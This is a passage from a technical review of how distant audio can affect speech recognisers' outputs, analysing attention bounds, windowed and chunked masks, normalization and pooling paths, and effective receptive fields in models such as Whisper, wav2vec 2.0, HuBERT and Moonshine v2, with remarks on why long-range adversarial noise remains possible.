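and ‖·‖ is here the largest stretching factor of a matrix. The bound grows as the square root of the number of frames, so doubling the length of a recording raises it by about 41%. They then measured the sensitivity of attention layers in BERT on extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland*. It grew more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the length, or 19% per doubling. On inputs built to be as sensitive as possible it followed the square root, so the worst case in the theorem does occur. In the pretrained GPT-2 it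 sometimes grew even faster than that, apparently because longer texts also produced larger vectors.

Yudin and colleagues replace part of this worst case with the weights a model computes for a particular input, which gives a tighter estimate for that input. On a vision Transformer, their estimate for the softmax exceeded the true value by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the best earlier formula they compared. They also trained image classifiers with a penalty on this quantity and report better resistance to adversarial images, but neither result was on speech.

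The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes dot-product attention as only locally Lipschitz, with bounds that grow with the sequence length and the size of the input. Kim and colleagues proposed a replacement that has a global Lipschitz constant. It computes scores from the distance between two frames instead of a dot product, and uses the same matrix for queries and keys. In a small language model, it performed almost as well as the standard form. But the replacement's bound also grows with the number of frames, and its softmax weights are all positive, so every pair of time steps stays connected.

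These bounds cover one layer. Multiplying them through 12 or 24 layers gives a bound so large that it would exclude almost nothing. Removing connections is an easier way to get a usable guarantee about distant audio than limiting their strength.

### Whisper's encoder and the wav2vec 2.0 Transformer

Whisper's encoder takes 30 seconds of audio at a time, and shorter recordings are padded at the end. *Moonshine v2* (Kudlur, King et al., 2026) describes the encoder's attention as global and its frame rate as 50 per second, which gives 1,500 frames. Each head in each layer computes a weight for every pair of frames, 1,500 × 1,500 or 2.25 million in all, so any moment in the 30 seconds can affect the encoder's output for any other. For a 7.4-second utterance, about three quarters of the frames are padding.

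In a recording longer than 30 seconds, the encoder processes each 30-second window separately, so its attention cannot carry a disturbance from one window to the next.

The same formulas apply when Whisper's decoder attends to the encoder's output frames, except that the query comes from the text generated so far. Noise can therefore gain attention weight twice, once when the encoder mixes the frames and again when the decoder attends to them. The success of Raina and colleagues' burst does not show which stage contributed more.

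wav2vec 2.0 uses CTC, so only its encoder can connect distant frames. The encoder's Transformer has 12 blocks in the smaller version and 24 in the larger. The positional convolution before the first block spreads a disturbance across frames.

That convolution supplies information about the order of frames, which self-attention alone does not use. Baevski and colleagues use it instead of a fixed code for each position, and the model adds its output to the original frames. The kernel works in 16 separate groups of channels, which reduces the number of weights but does not change how far it reaches in time. One altered frame can change the queries, keys and values of up to 128 frames, or 2.56 seconds, about a third of a 7.4-second recording. The derivative above assumed an unaltered x_t, so it leaves out part of the effect for those frames. One attention layer can then carry the change to the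 rest of the recording.

A trained model may not use all the time steps it can attend to. Meng and colleagues estimate that the effective context of HuBERT, a model with a very similar design, is about two seconds on either side.

### Attention with a window

The simplest way to restrict attention is a mask, which sets the scores of forbidden pairs of time steps to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes their weights exactly zero, whatever the audio.

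Engineers introduced such masks mainly to save time. The number of operations in full attention grows with the square of the recording's length, and the encoder cannot finish until the speaker stops. Kudlur and colleagues estimate that once the audio exceeds 4.1 seconds, a mid-sized full-attention encoder on a powerful portable device would take more than 250 milliseconds, a common limit for comfortable conversation.

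Suppose that each frame can use only the h frames on either side of it. In one layer it depends on audio up to h frames away. The outermost of those frames, in the next layer, have themselves drawn on frames h further out. After L layers the reach is

L · h frames in each direction

This is the recursion for convolutions with kernel size 2h + 1 and stride 1, so L layers have a receptive field of 2Lh + 1 frames. With h = 8, 20-millisecond frames and 12 layers, the receptive field extends 96 frames, or 1.92 seconds, in each direction. One altered frame can therefore change at most 193 outputs, however high its attention score.

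Other layers add to this reach. If the 12-block wav2vec 2.0 had such windows and kept its positional convolution, the convolution would add about 1.28 seconds on each side, bringing the reach on each side to 3.2 seconds, 60% of it from the attention windows.

A window can include more frames on one side than the other. If each of L layers attends to p past frames and f future frames, the receptive field extends L · p frames back and L · f frames ahead. Because the look-ahead grows with depth, even a small f can delay live transcription. With 4 future frames in each of 12 layers, the encoder must wait for 48 frames, nearly a second of audio.

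### Why a chunk mask caps look-ahead but not memory

A chunk mask avoids that growth by dividing the frames into consecutive groups and letting each frame use only all of its own group and a set number of earlier groups. *Voxtral Realtime*, a 2026 report on a streaming recogniser of that name, lists chunking among the usual ways to limit later context in streaming transducers.

Suppose each frame can attend only to its own group of 16 frames, or 320 milliseconds, and to the group before it. The first frame of a group can use the 15 frames after it. The second layer adds no later frames, because those 15 also had no access to anything beyond the end of the group. The group boundaries are the same in every layer, so the look-ahead stays at 300 milliseconds or less at any depth.

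Each layer extends the receptive field one group further into the past. In the first layer, group 20 uses group 19. In the second layer, it uses a version of group 19 that contains information from group 18. After 12 layers, it depends on everything back to group 8, which starts 3.84 seconds before group 20. If each layer can instead use all earlier groups, the receptive field extends to the beginning of the recording.

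A disturbance in group 8 can therefore change every output in groups 8 to 20, but none in groups 1 to 7. A chunk mask does not make the groups independent, though cutting the waveform into separate inputs may.

### Two streaming recognisers from 2026

Moonshine v2, the recogniser that Kudlur and colleagues describe, has a windowed encoder with 20-millisecond frames. Every layer can use 16 past frames. Only the first two and last two layers can also use future frames, and they can each use 4.

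The look-ahead in all three sizes of the model is 4 layers × 4 frames = 16 frames, or 320 milliseconds, which matches the figure in the paper. The reach into the past depends on the number of layers.

| Version | Layers | Reach back | Look-ahead | Outputs that one altered frame can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 6 | 96 frames, 1.92 s | 0.32 s | 113 |
| Small | 10 | 160 frames, 3.20 s | 0.32 s | 177 |
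| Medium | 14 | 224 frames, 4.48 s | 0.32 s | 241 |

These counts are for the frames that enter the encoder. The small convolutions that produce those frames use no later audio, but they extend the receptive field slightly further into the past. The encoder has no positional convolution or other positional encoding, so nothing else inside it widens the windows.

A model with such a short receptive field can still be accurate. The medium version has a WER of 2.08% on clean LibriSpeech recordings and 5.00% on the harder ones. It also had more training data than the original Moonshine, roughly 300,000 hours against 200,000, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of the windows.

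The bound applies only to the encoder. Moonshine v2 has an attention decoder, through which a disturbance in the first second can still change the last word of the transcript. Kudlur and colleagues mention CTC and transducer outputs as a possible next step to improve speed. Greedy CTC decoding would also apply the encoder's limit to the choice of character at each frame.

*Voxtral Realtime* (2026) describes a causal encoder with 32 layers, each with a sliding window of 750 frames, or 15 seconds. An altered frame cannot change any earlier encoder output, but it can affect outputs up to about eight minutes later because the windows add up across layers. This is far longer than the 30 seconds covered by Whisper's full attention. The term "sliding window" describes a single layer, and the receptive field of the whole stack can be much larger.

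Later audio can still affect the text for a word because the decoder outputs text after a delay, which users can set between 80 milliseconds and 2.4 seconds. On short English recordings, the average WER is 9.95% with a delay of 240 milliseconds, 8.47% with 480 milliseconds and 7.72% with 2.4 seconds, compared with 8.39% for Whisper, which has access to the whole recording. Most of the benefit of later audio comes from the first half-second or so. Each decoder layer also attends back over 8,192 of the decoder's own steps, which span nearly 11 minutes at 80 milliseconds a step, so a disturbance at the start of any ordinary utterance is within the receptive field of every word that follows.

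## Normalization and pooling as further paths across time

The recursion for kernels, strides and dilations counts only the paths that run through convolutions. Most networks also contain normalization layers, which subtract a mean from their inputs and divide by a standard deviation to keep the values in a steady range. Sequence-pooled normalization calculates both along the time axis of the current recording. Every frame can then affect every other frame through these two numbers, so the receptive field covers the whole recording, even if the kernels span only a few milliseconds.

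### The derivative of a normalised value

Let S be the set of values that share one mean μ and one standard deviation σ, for example one channel over the whole recording, and let |S| be the number of values in it. The layer computes

z_t = γ (x_t − μ) / σ + β

where γ and β are trained numbers. A change to x_τ moves the mean at the rate 1/|S| and the standard deviation at the rate x̂_τ/|S|, where x̂_τ = (x_τ − μ)/σ. If τ = t, it also changes the numerator directly. Together these effects give the derivative in Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*:

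∂z_t/∂x_τ = (γ/σ) [ δ_tτ − (1 + x̂_t x̂_τ) / |S| ]

Here δ_tτ is 1 if τ = t and 0 otherwise. For a distant time step, only the fraction remains, so its influence is of order 1/|S|. In a recording with thousands of frames, this influence looks small enough to ignore.

However, the distant terms do not cancel each other. Adding the same constant to every value in S raises the mean by that constant and leaves z_t unchanged, so for a fixed t the derivatives sum to zero. The distant terms therefore sum to the negative of the direct term. In a numerical check with 256 values, Tian found a direct term of 0.9766 and distant terms that averaged 0.0046 in size and summed to −0.9766. Because each distant term is so small, an engineer who disturbs one time step at a time could easily miss the connection.

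That sum gives the effect of shifting all the other values by the same small amount. A burst that shifts 1% of them, all in one direction, has only about 1% of that effect through the mean. It can have a larger effect through the standard deviation, which depends on squared deviations.

### What a loud burst does to the other frames

Suppose the values in a channel have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a burst raises 1% of them to ten times the usual standard deviation without moving the mean. The pooled variance becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, so the standard deviation grows to about 1.41. The layer divides every value by this, so the values outside the burst shrink to about 0.71 of what they were.

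The derivative at the undisturbed recording predicts a much smaller change: a 9% rise in the standard deviation, which would leave the other frames at about 0.91. As with attention weights, influence measured on clean speech underestimates the effect of a large disturbance. If the burst reaches thirty times the usual standard deviation, the other frames shrink to 0.32.

If the layer normalises the waveform, only a loud sound can noticeably shrink the values at other moments. Noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, measured over the whole recording, adds about 1% to the variance and shrinks everything by half a percent. Inside the network, the loudness of the noise doesn't directly limit the effect, because an attacker can shape a quiet sound to produce unusually large values in particular channels. If the layer normalises each channel separately, those channels shrink at every other moment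 while the rest keep their size. Later layers may tolerate this change in the balance between channels less well than a uniform change in volume.

### Which layers open a path

Tian's test can be applied using only the layer's definition. A layer creates a path across time if, at inference (when the trained model processes new recordings), it computes its statistics from the current input along the time axis.

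| Layer | Values that share a mean and standard deviation | Path across time at inference |
|---|---|---|
| Instance normalization | One channel, all time steps | Yes |
| Group normalization | A group of channels, all time steps | Yes |
| Global layer normalization | All channels, all time steps | Yes |
| Cumulative layer normalization | All channels, time steps up to t | From past to future only |
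| Per-frame layer normalization | All channels of one frame | No |
| Batch normalization | One channel, all time steps in a training batch | No, the layer uses stored averages |

Batch normalization computes its statistics across time steps during training, but at inference it normally uses averages stored during training. The derivative of the layer's output at one time step with respect to its input at any other is then exactly zero. The path across time returns if the layer stays in training mode or if the program recalculates the statistics to adapt to new audio.

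Cumulative normalization, like a causal convolution, uses no future frames, so it suits live transcription, but a disturbance can still affect all later outputs. After t frames, the effect of each past frame through the statistics is of order 1/t, compared with 1/|S| when the statistics cover the full recording, so a burst near the start has its largest effect on the frames soon after it.

A normalization layer's name is not enough to tell whether it mixes information across time. In Transformers, "layer normalization" usually means the per-frame version. But *Spooky Action at a Distance* (Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines LayerNorm as pooling over channels and positions together, which makes it the same as group normalization with a single group.

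### The earlier observation

Pfrommer and colleagues had already shown that normalization can carry information past the receptive field of the convolutions. They trained a convolutional network to take a sequence of 600 random numbers and output the position of each one on a linear scale from −0.5 to 0.5. The kernels reached 64 steps in each direction. Without normalization, the network could locate positions only near the two ends, where its receptive field included the zero padding. In the middle, the receptive field contained only random numbers, and the average output was zero. With instance normalization, the average output rose along the entire sequence.

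They attribute this to the input that neighbouring positions share, which lets one position alter the pooled statistics in a way that a neighbour can recognise, so that information moves along the sequence over several layers. They tested this with two noise sequences connected only through a shared normalization layer. The network learned to tell the sequences apart once they shared about half of their 129 values. Group normalization also worked, and more groups let information travel further because each group has its own mean and standard deviation. Batch normalization worked with batches of four sequences, but only while the network used the current batch's statistics. Pfrommer and colleagues found that using stored averages instead removed the ability completely.

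### How much context the statistics can supply

Tian measured how much of a network's useful context can come from this path, using tasks where the best possible accuracy is known. In the synthetic task, each of 4,096 positions has one of two labels, and the label rarely changes from one position to the next. The best guess from the input at a single position is right only 51.6% of the time. A program that sees nine positions can reach about 54.8% accuracy, and one that uses the whole sequence optimally can reach 97.6%.

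A network whose convolutions reached nine positions scored 0.967 with normalization statistics pooled across the sequence. With statistics computed separately at each position, the same network scored about 0.547, almost exactly the highest score that nine positions allow. Pooling helped so much because most of these sequences have a single label throughout, and averaging over thousands of positions reveals that label.

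Tian also ran Conv-TasNet, a convolutional network designed to separate overlapping speakers, on a version of the synthetic task with slightly more frequent label changes and an optimum of 0.952.

| Normalization in Conv-TasNet | Accuracy, kernels reaching 7 positions | Accuracy, kernels reaching 1,027 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Global, over all time steps | 0.925 | 0.941 |
| Cumulative, over past time steps | 0.868 | 0.919 |
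| Per position | 0.542 | 0.875 |

Widening the receptive field of the convolutions raised accuracy by 33 percentage points with per-position statistics, but by less than 2 with global ones.

The results were similar on genomes, where the task was to identify which of two populations each part of a chromosome came from. On sequences assembled from real human DNA, widening the receptive field from 9 to 2,049 positions improved performance by 21.9 percentage points with per-position statistics and by 1.8 points with pooled statistics. In simulated genomes, batch normalization with stored averages behaved like no normalization, as the test predicts.

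These experiments used synthetic and genomic data and did not include speech or attacks. The advantage also depends on labels that rarely change. When the labels changed about 3 times per synthetic sequence, the gain from a wider receptive field was 2.1 times as large with per-position statistics as with pooled ones. At about 20 changes, it was only 1.2 times as large. The characters in a transcript change several times a second, so an average over the utterance probably carries little information about the character at one frame. It could be more useful for properties that stay constant, such as the speaker's voice or the microphone. But a path that contributes little to accuracy can still carry a disturbance, and Tian's accuracy figures do not measure that risk.

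Pooled statistics improved a Transformer with full attention by only 0.25 percentage points at most, because its attention layers already had access to the whole sequence. Pooling therefore matters most in models whose other layers have a limited reach.

It can also distort measurements of what those other layers do. On the real DNA sequences, removing the wide-reaching blocks from a trained network with pooled statistics lowered accuracy by 29.2 percentage points, while training the smaller network from scratch lowered it by only 1.8 percentage points. The removed blocks contained normalization layers, so removing them cut part of the path through the statistics as well as the path through the convolutions.

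### wav2vec 2.0 and the scale of the waveform

wav2vec 2.0 has a path of this kind in each of its two designs. In the general design, Baevski and colleagues scale the raw waveform to mean 0 and variance 1 before the first convolution. For the models they pretrained on LibriSpeech, they left the waveform as it was and normalised the output of the first convolutional layer instead.

In released code, this second method is called group normalization. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchaudio.models.wav2vec2 model*, the "group_norm" mode applies a single normalization, in the first convolution block. Group normalization is the default for wav2vec 2.0 in the *Transformers documentation* for Hugging Face's model library, where the default network has 12 Transformer blocks, as the smaller version does.

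The first layer produces 3,200 outputs a second in each channel, or nearly 24,000 in a 7.4-second recording, so each distant output has only a tiny influence of its own. But through the shared statistics, a 100-millisecond burst can still change all of the roughly 370 frames before they reach the Transformer. The kernel calculation, which gave 400 samples per frame, had limited the burst to at most 7 frames.

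The Transformer's attention already connects those frames, so normalization does not enlarge the receptive field of the final output. Normalization matters when an engineer restricts attention to a window and expects the kernels and windows together to limit how far a disturbance spreads. That limit fails if the first layer still normalizes over the full recording. For the same reason, cutting the audio into pieces isolates them only if the program normalizes each piece separately.

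Because the program divides the waveform by its standard deviation, even adding silence changes the speech elsewhere in the recording. If the silence doubles the recording's length, the standard deviation falls to 0.71 of its previous value and the program amplifies the speech by a factor of 1.41. A GitHub bug report described a related problem in the Transformers library, fixed in a later release, where the same recording was scaled differently depending on the length of the other recordings in the batch. The library's tests, in a copy at Hugging Face, check that each waveform has mean 0 and variance 1 over its own length, excluding padding.

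SpeechBrain, another speech toolkit, reads the waveform normalization setting from the downloaded model file by default. Two models with the same kernels can therefore differ in which parts of the input each frame depends on, so an engineer has to check the settings as well as the layer table.

Tian surveyed the code of 13 published models for labelling sequences, four of them for speaker diarization (working out who spoke when). Only one of those four met the test, the first stage of pyannote.audio, which applies instance normalization to the current input. Another diarization model's paper specifies input normalization, but the released code never applies it, so relying on the paper would have given the wrong answer.

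### Whisper's spectrogram floor

In Whisper, a loud sound can change the input values at distant moments before the neural network runs. A copy of the code on Hugging Face takes the base-10 logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, finds the largest value in the spectrogram, and raises any value more than 8 below that maximum to 8 below it. Mintlify's documentation page for the function, *log mel spectrogram*, gives the resulting range as 80 dB.

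A loud burst can raise this floor everywhere. If it is 30 dB stronger than the strongest speech value, the floor rises by 30 dB and erases differences between sounds that were 50 to 80 dB below the speech peak. These sounds are very faint, so losing them may do little harm. Padding is affected more. When the program pads a short recording with silence before computing the spectrogram, as in Mintlify's example, the padded frames are normally at the floor value. The code's last step adds 4 to each value and divides the result by 4, so a 10 dB rise in the maximum raises the network's input by 0.25 throughout the padding, which fills most of the window for a typical LibriSpeech recording.

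The floor depends only on the loudest value, so a perturbation that leaves this maximum unchanged has no effect by this route, however long it lasts, whereas it could still shift an average. The function takes the maximum over all the audio it receives. If a program computes one spectrogram for a long recording and then splits it into 30-second windows, the loudest moment in the recording sets the floor for every window.

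### Squeeze-and-excitation

Some speech models pool over time deliberately, to give a convolutional network information about the whole utterance. Squeeze-and-excitation averages the frames into a single vector, computes one factor per channel from that average, and multiplies every frame by those factors. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *ContextNet*, introduced it into a convolutional recogniser with a transducer decoder. Majumdar, Balam and colleagues (2021), in *Citrinet*, added it to a design similar to QuartzNet, with CTC output. The calculation is

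x̄ = (1/T) Σ_t x_t

θ = sigmoid( W_2 · act(W_1 x̄ + b_1) + b_2 )

y_t = θ ∘ x_t

where T is the number of frames, "act" is a simple nonlinear function, the W and b are trained weights, and ∘ multiplies channel by channel. The sigmoid keeps each factor between 0 and 1.

For a frame τ other than t, the derivative is

∂y_t/∂x_τ = (1/T) · diag(x_t) · ∂θ/∂x̄

where diag(x_t) is the matrix with the entries of x_t on its diagonal. The position of τ does not appear, so a frame six seconds away has the same influence through this module as the next frame. A burst that changes many frames, or a few frames by a large amount, can move the average. If it lowers the input to the sigmoid for one channel from 2 to −2, the factor falls from 0.88 to 0.12, and that channel nearly disappears from the entire recording. Both recognisers repeat the module in block after block.

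Both groups also tested how much the length of the pooled context matters by averaging over a limited window instead of the whole utterance.

| Pooling window | ContextNet WER, clean | ContextNet WER, harder | Citrinet WER, clean | Citrinet WER, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 2.6% | 6.9% | 3.56% | 9.09% |
| 256 frames | 2.3% | 5.5% | 3.36% | 8.61% |
| 512 frames | 2.3% | 5.2% | 3.27% | 8.26% |
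| 1,024 frames | 2.3% | 5.1% | 3.15% | 8.04% |
| Whole utterance | 2.3% | 4.9% | 3.12% | 7.99% |

The improvement from no module to 256 frames may come partly from the module's additional weights. Changing the window adds no weights, however, and in the later rows a longer window still helped on the harder recordings.

A pooling window with a fixed number of frames covers more time in ContextNet's later blocks, because the sequence gets shorter as it passes through the network. In the first blocks, frames are 10 milliseconds apart, so a 256-frame window covers only 2.6 seconds. By the last blocks, frames are 80 milliseconds apart, the output spacing given in *Investigating End-to-End ASR Architectures for Long Form Audio Transcription*, and the same window covers about 20 seconds, longer than most of the test recordings. The experiment therefore mainly limits pooling in the earlier blocks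 and in long recordings.

Han and colleagues argue that convolutional recognisers had fallen behind recurrent networks and Transformers mainly because they lacked global context. Yet even without squeeze-and-excitation, their network's kernels and strides give it a receptive field of 1,937 spectrogram frames, or 19.4 seconds. This extends 9.7 seconds to each side of an output, so an output anywhere in a LibriSpeech test recording of average length can draw on the whole recording. For such recordings, squeeze-and-excitation gave the network a shorter route to audio that it could already reach through dozens of convolutions but may have used very little.

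## How much influence distant audio has in trained models

QuartzNet's receptive field is 80 seconds long, and full self-attention covers the entire recording. But in trained models, audio close to an output usually affects it far more than audio several seconds away.

### Why influence forms a bell curve

In a convolutional stack, influence fades towards the edges of the receptive field because fewer paths connect the inputs there to the output. For example, in a stack of four layers with kernel size 2, stride 1 and both weights equal to 1/2, each output depends on five inputs. One path leads to each of the outermost inputs, four to each of their neighbours and six to the middle one. Each path contributes (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, so the influences are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16.

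Luo and colleagues generalise this by treating each path as a random walk. If a kernel's weights are positive and add up to 1, they can serve as the probabilities of a random step. The influence of an input is then the probability that n steps, one per layer, end at that input. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent steps approaches a bell curve, and its variance is n times the variance of one step. The width of the curve therefore grows with the square root of depth. For n layers with kernel size k, stride 1 and equal weights, the standard deviation is

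√( n (k² − 1) / 12 )

Ten layers of kernel size 3 have a receptive field of 21 steps and a standard deviation of 2.6. With forty layers, the receptive field grows to 81 steps but the standard deviation only doubles, to 5.2.

The same calculation can be applied roughly to QuartzNet 15x5. If every kernel had equal weights and there were no residual connections, adding the variances of its layers would give a standard deviation of about 290 spectrogram frames, or 2.9 seconds. About 95% of the influence on an output would then come from audio within 5.8 seconds of it, although the receptive field extends 40 seconds each way.

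Real kernels also have negative weights, so contributions from different paths can cancel. For random weights with mean zero, Luo and colleagues show that the variance of the derivative follows the bell curve instead. Their proof assumes that the layers have similar weights. It describes the curve's overall shape, so single time steps can deviate. In simulated networks, the curve's width grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Strides and dilation widened the curve, while residual connections narrowed it.

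Training can also widen the effective receptive field. In an image network with a theoretical receptive field 505 pixels across, the effective field grew from about 100 to about 150 pixels during training, which is still less than a third of the theoretical width.

In *ECAPA2*, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2024) found the same shape in two convolutional networks for speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. They first computed derivatives with random weights, switching off the strides in one of the networks. For the trained networks, they used conductance, which adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline input to a real recording. On a four-second sample, the resulting curves closely followed those for random weights. But these measurements stop just before the layer that pools over the whole recording, and through that layer any moment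 can still affect the final description of the voice. The two networks were about equally accurate on intact speech, but one lost much more accuracy than the other when they masked longer runs of frames.

### Measuring effective context in speech Transformers

Meng and colleagues measured the effective context of models with self-attention in two ways. The truncation method computes one output from the whole recording and again from only the W frames on either side:

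d( [f(x_1, …, x_T)]_t , [f(x_(t−W), …, x_(t+W))]_t )

Here d is either the distance between the two output vectors or the change in error rate, averaged over outputs and recordings. If d is small, the model hardly used the audio outside the window.

The second method computes the influence s(t, τ) for every pair of time steps, which takes one backward pass for each entry of the output vector. It then adds up the influences at each time shift σ over all outputs and recordings:

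S(σ) = Σ_n Σ_t s_n(t, t + σ)

where n numbers the recordings. Meng and colleagues divide the result by its total, so that the values of S add up to 1. They call 1 − S(0) the contextualization. It is the share of the influence that comes from frames other than the central one.

Meng and colleagues applied truncation to HuBERT, using recordings of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* that lasted 7.8 seconds on average. A simple classifier predicted phones, the individual speech sounds, from the vectors in each layer. Its error rate leveled off once the window reached 2 seconds, and the vectors stabilized at 4 seconds. They conclude that the effective context is about two seconds on either side. This matches the 4-second figure if 4 seconds is the window's total length, which is how the paper describes its later 10-second window. In that case, the phone classifier would need only about one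 second on either side.

How much context a model uses also depends on its task. Meng and colleagues trained three Transformers with the same six-layer design, one each to predict pitch, phones and words. In all three, the influence of surrounding audio was roughly symmetric and dropped steeply within 0.7 seconds. The pitch model used the least context and the word model used the most.

They then compared HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, a third model pretrained on unlabelled speech. Contextualization rose over the first seven of the 12 Transformer layers and then levelled off, below the value for the supervised phone model. Layers with more contextualization generally gave better phone and word predictions, except for the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0. The derivatives are taken with respect to the output of the convolutional feature encoder, so they leave out the path through pooled normalization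 in wav2vec 2.0's first convolutional layer.

### HuBERT with limited history

If distant audio matters little, a model should work almost as well without it. Meng and colleagues tested this by running HuBERT with a sliding window, without retraining the model or the phone classifier.

| Audio available for each output | Phone error rate |
|---|---|
| Whole recording | 11.9% |
| All earlier audio and 400 ms of later audio | 12.5% |
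| 2 s of earlier audio and 400 ms of later audio | 13.7% |

The paper's introduction gives the loss in the last case as 1.5 percentage points, but the error rates reported with the experiment differ by 1.8 points, which is about 15% more phone errors than with the whole recording. Two thirds of the increase came from removing audio more than two seconds in the past, so HuBERT made some use of that audio.

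*On-device Streaming Discrete Speech Units* (2025) restricted the attention windows of a pretrained speech model and found that wider windows gave better results. Windows covering only past or only future frames did significantly worse than two-sided windows of the same size, which fits the symmetric influence that Meng and colleagues measured.

### Recognisers trained on transcripts

A recogniser trained to transcribe speech may use context differently from a HuBERT model that predicts phones. *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems* (Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani, 2021) studies DeepSpeech2, which has two convolutional layers, five bidirectional recurrent layers and CTC output. The paper avoids derivatives because, in a nonlinear network, it is unclear how the derivative at one input relates to the overall computation.

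Instead, they cut speech into segments of between 20 milliseconds and 2.48 seconds and joined them in two random orders, so that each segment had different neighbours in each version. If a unit in the network responds to a segment the same way in both versions, the neighbours do not affect its response. They defined a unit's integration window as the segment length at which the two responses reached a correlation of 0.75. The median window was 58 milliseconds in the first convolutional layer and 592 milliseconds in the last recurrent layer. Training shortened the windows in the early layers and lengthened them in the later ones.

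The threshold allows some influence from further away. If the effects of the segment and its neighbours add up, a correlation of 0.75 means that a quarter of the variation in the response comes from outside the segment. The windows in the later layers also lengthened almost in proportion when Keshishian and colleagues slowed the recordings down, so those layers seem to follow units such as phones or words rather than a fixed length of time.

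Meng and colleagues left Whisper for future work, and the evidence on it is less direct. According to *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), earlier studies found that Whisper's encoder attends mostly to nearby frames. But the similarity between its output frames falls only over the first two steps of distance and then levels off. If processing were purely local, the similarity would keep falling. Frames can be similar without depending on the same audio, so this result does not show how long the effective context is.

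*Do we really need Self-Attention for Streaming Automatic Speech Recognition?* (2026) also found that attention was mostly short-range in a Conformer with a transducer decoder. The recogniser still worked reasonably well when only the attention weights between nearby frames were kept. However, it received audio in isolated pieces of 1.28 seconds, so it could not have learned to use more distant audio.

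### Gains from minutes of context

Some recognisers do use much longer stretches of audio. In *Beyond the Utterance*, Flynn and Ragni (2026) trained Conformer models with CTC output on 58,000 hours of podcasts, giving each model a different context length between 10 seconds and an hour. A model with short context can score worse simply because more of its words lie near the edge of a piece of audio, so Flynn and Ragni processed each test recording whole and limited only the attention window.

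With 5.5 minutes of context, the WER on recordings of company earnings calls was 11.2% lower than with the 10-second model, and with 21.8 minutes it was 11.5% lower. More context brought no further gain. On podcasts similar to the training data, the WER improved little beyond 20 to 80 seconds of context.

Flynn and Ragni then checked whether the models were using the distant audio itself. They replaced everything beyond a certain distance with random 20-second segments and measured the WER of the untouched part. Segments from other recordings raised the WER more than segments from elsewhere in the same recording. In a version with synthetic speech, both the words and the voice in the distant segments affected the WER. The WER also rose when they placed other TED talks before and after the one being transcribed, and training on joined recordings did not solve the problem. Speech far from a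 word can therefore affect its transcription without any attack. Because these models use CTC, the effect passes through the encoder.

Another of their experiments shows how context can matter more when a sound is unclear. In 20 short recordings, a speaker says a distorted sentence, a second speaker asks for a repetition, and the first speaker repeats the sentence clearly. The largest Whisper models transcribed a chosen word in the distorted sentence correctly in 85% of cases. Without the repetition, no model exceeded 35%. The test is small, but it suggests that Whisper can use later audio to work out an earlier word.

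Pretrained models also use the surrounding audio to fill gaps. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) compared the vectors that HuBERT and WavLM compute for a stretch of about 205 milliseconds when it is masked and when it is not. The two sets of vectors became more alike with each layer. Measurements on clear speech may therefore understate how much a model relies on context when noise covers the local sound.

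### Time-shuffled audio

In *Time Shuffle*, Deng, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that speech models rely mainly on local cues. They tested keyword spotting and speaker verification on recordings cut into three or five segments and randomly shuffled. For speech recognition, they shuffled the audio only within each phoneme, so the phonemes stayed in order.

| Task and measure | Original | Three segments | Five segments |
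|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting, accuracy of three models | 86–100% | 81–98% | 72–98% |
| Speaker verification, similarity to the original voice vector | 1.00 | 0.84–0.99 | 0.83–0.98 |
| Speech recognition, WER of three models (shuffled within phonemes) | 2–3% | 20–47% | 20–59% |

The abstract states that shuffled inputs retained 83.7% of the original accuracy. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated this figure, which seems to combine accuracy, vector similarity and WER. The figure also makes the recognition results look better than they are. For wav2vec 2.0, the paper counts a WER of 20% as 81% of the original performance, although the model made ten times as many errors as it did with unshuffled inputs.

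The results suggest that many decisions don't depend on the exact order of sounds, but a model can ignore order and still depend on the whole recording. For example, every frame contributes to an average over all frames, but shuffling them doesn't change it. The recognition test provides even less evidence about distant audio, because it moved sounds only within a phoneme. The models may have used the surrounding words to make up for the damage.

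### Why a short effective context does not rule out long-range attacks

Noise three seconds away from a word could still do harm even if HuBERT's effective context is two seconds on either side, because S(σ) is an average. Suppose a frame three seconds away has an influence of 0.2 on one output in a hundred and none on the others. The average is only 0.002, but an attacker needs only the one sensitive output. Dividing S(σ) by its total also removes the absolute scale, so a model whose derivatives are all ten times as large has the same curve.

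Small influences can also add up. For a small disturbance Δx, the change in output t is, to first order, at most

‖Δy_t‖ ≤ Σ_τ s(t, τ) · ‖Δx_τ‖

Suppose a recording lasts 7.4 seconds and has 370 frames, each a single number. About 170 of them are more than two seconds from an output in the middle. Suppose also that the central frame has an influence of 0.2 on that output, each distant frame has an influence of 0.001, and the noise changes a frame by 1 in either direction.

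| Frames changed | First-order change in the output |
|---|---|
| The central frame | 0.2 |
| One distant frame | 0.001 |
| 32 distant frames (0.64 s), best choice of directions | 0.032 |
| All 170 distant frames, best choice of directions | 0.17 |
| All 170 distant frames, random directions | typically about 0.013 |

Each distant frame has 200 times less influence on the output than the central one, but changing all the distant frames together can have almost the same effect as changing the central one. Random noise in the distant frames has only about a thirteenth of that combined effect because most of the contributions cancel. An attacker can use the derivatives of the output with respect to the input to choose changes whose effects don't cancel.

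This assumes a limit on the change to each frame. If the limit is on the total energy of the noise, the attacker has to divide that energy among the frames, and the 170 distant frames can change the output by only 0.013, compared with 0.2 for the central frame. Small influences also add up to little over a short burst. The total for the 0.64-second burst in the table is 0.032, so accumulation alone is unlikely to explain how a burst of that length silenced Whisper.

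A larger disturbance can increase the influence itself, which the first-order formula leaves out. A bound that also holds for large disturbances needs the highest influence anywhere on the straight line from the original input to the disturbed one:

‖Δy_t‖ ≤ Σ_τ max_(0≤α≤1) s(t, τ; x + αΔx) · ‖Δx_τ‖

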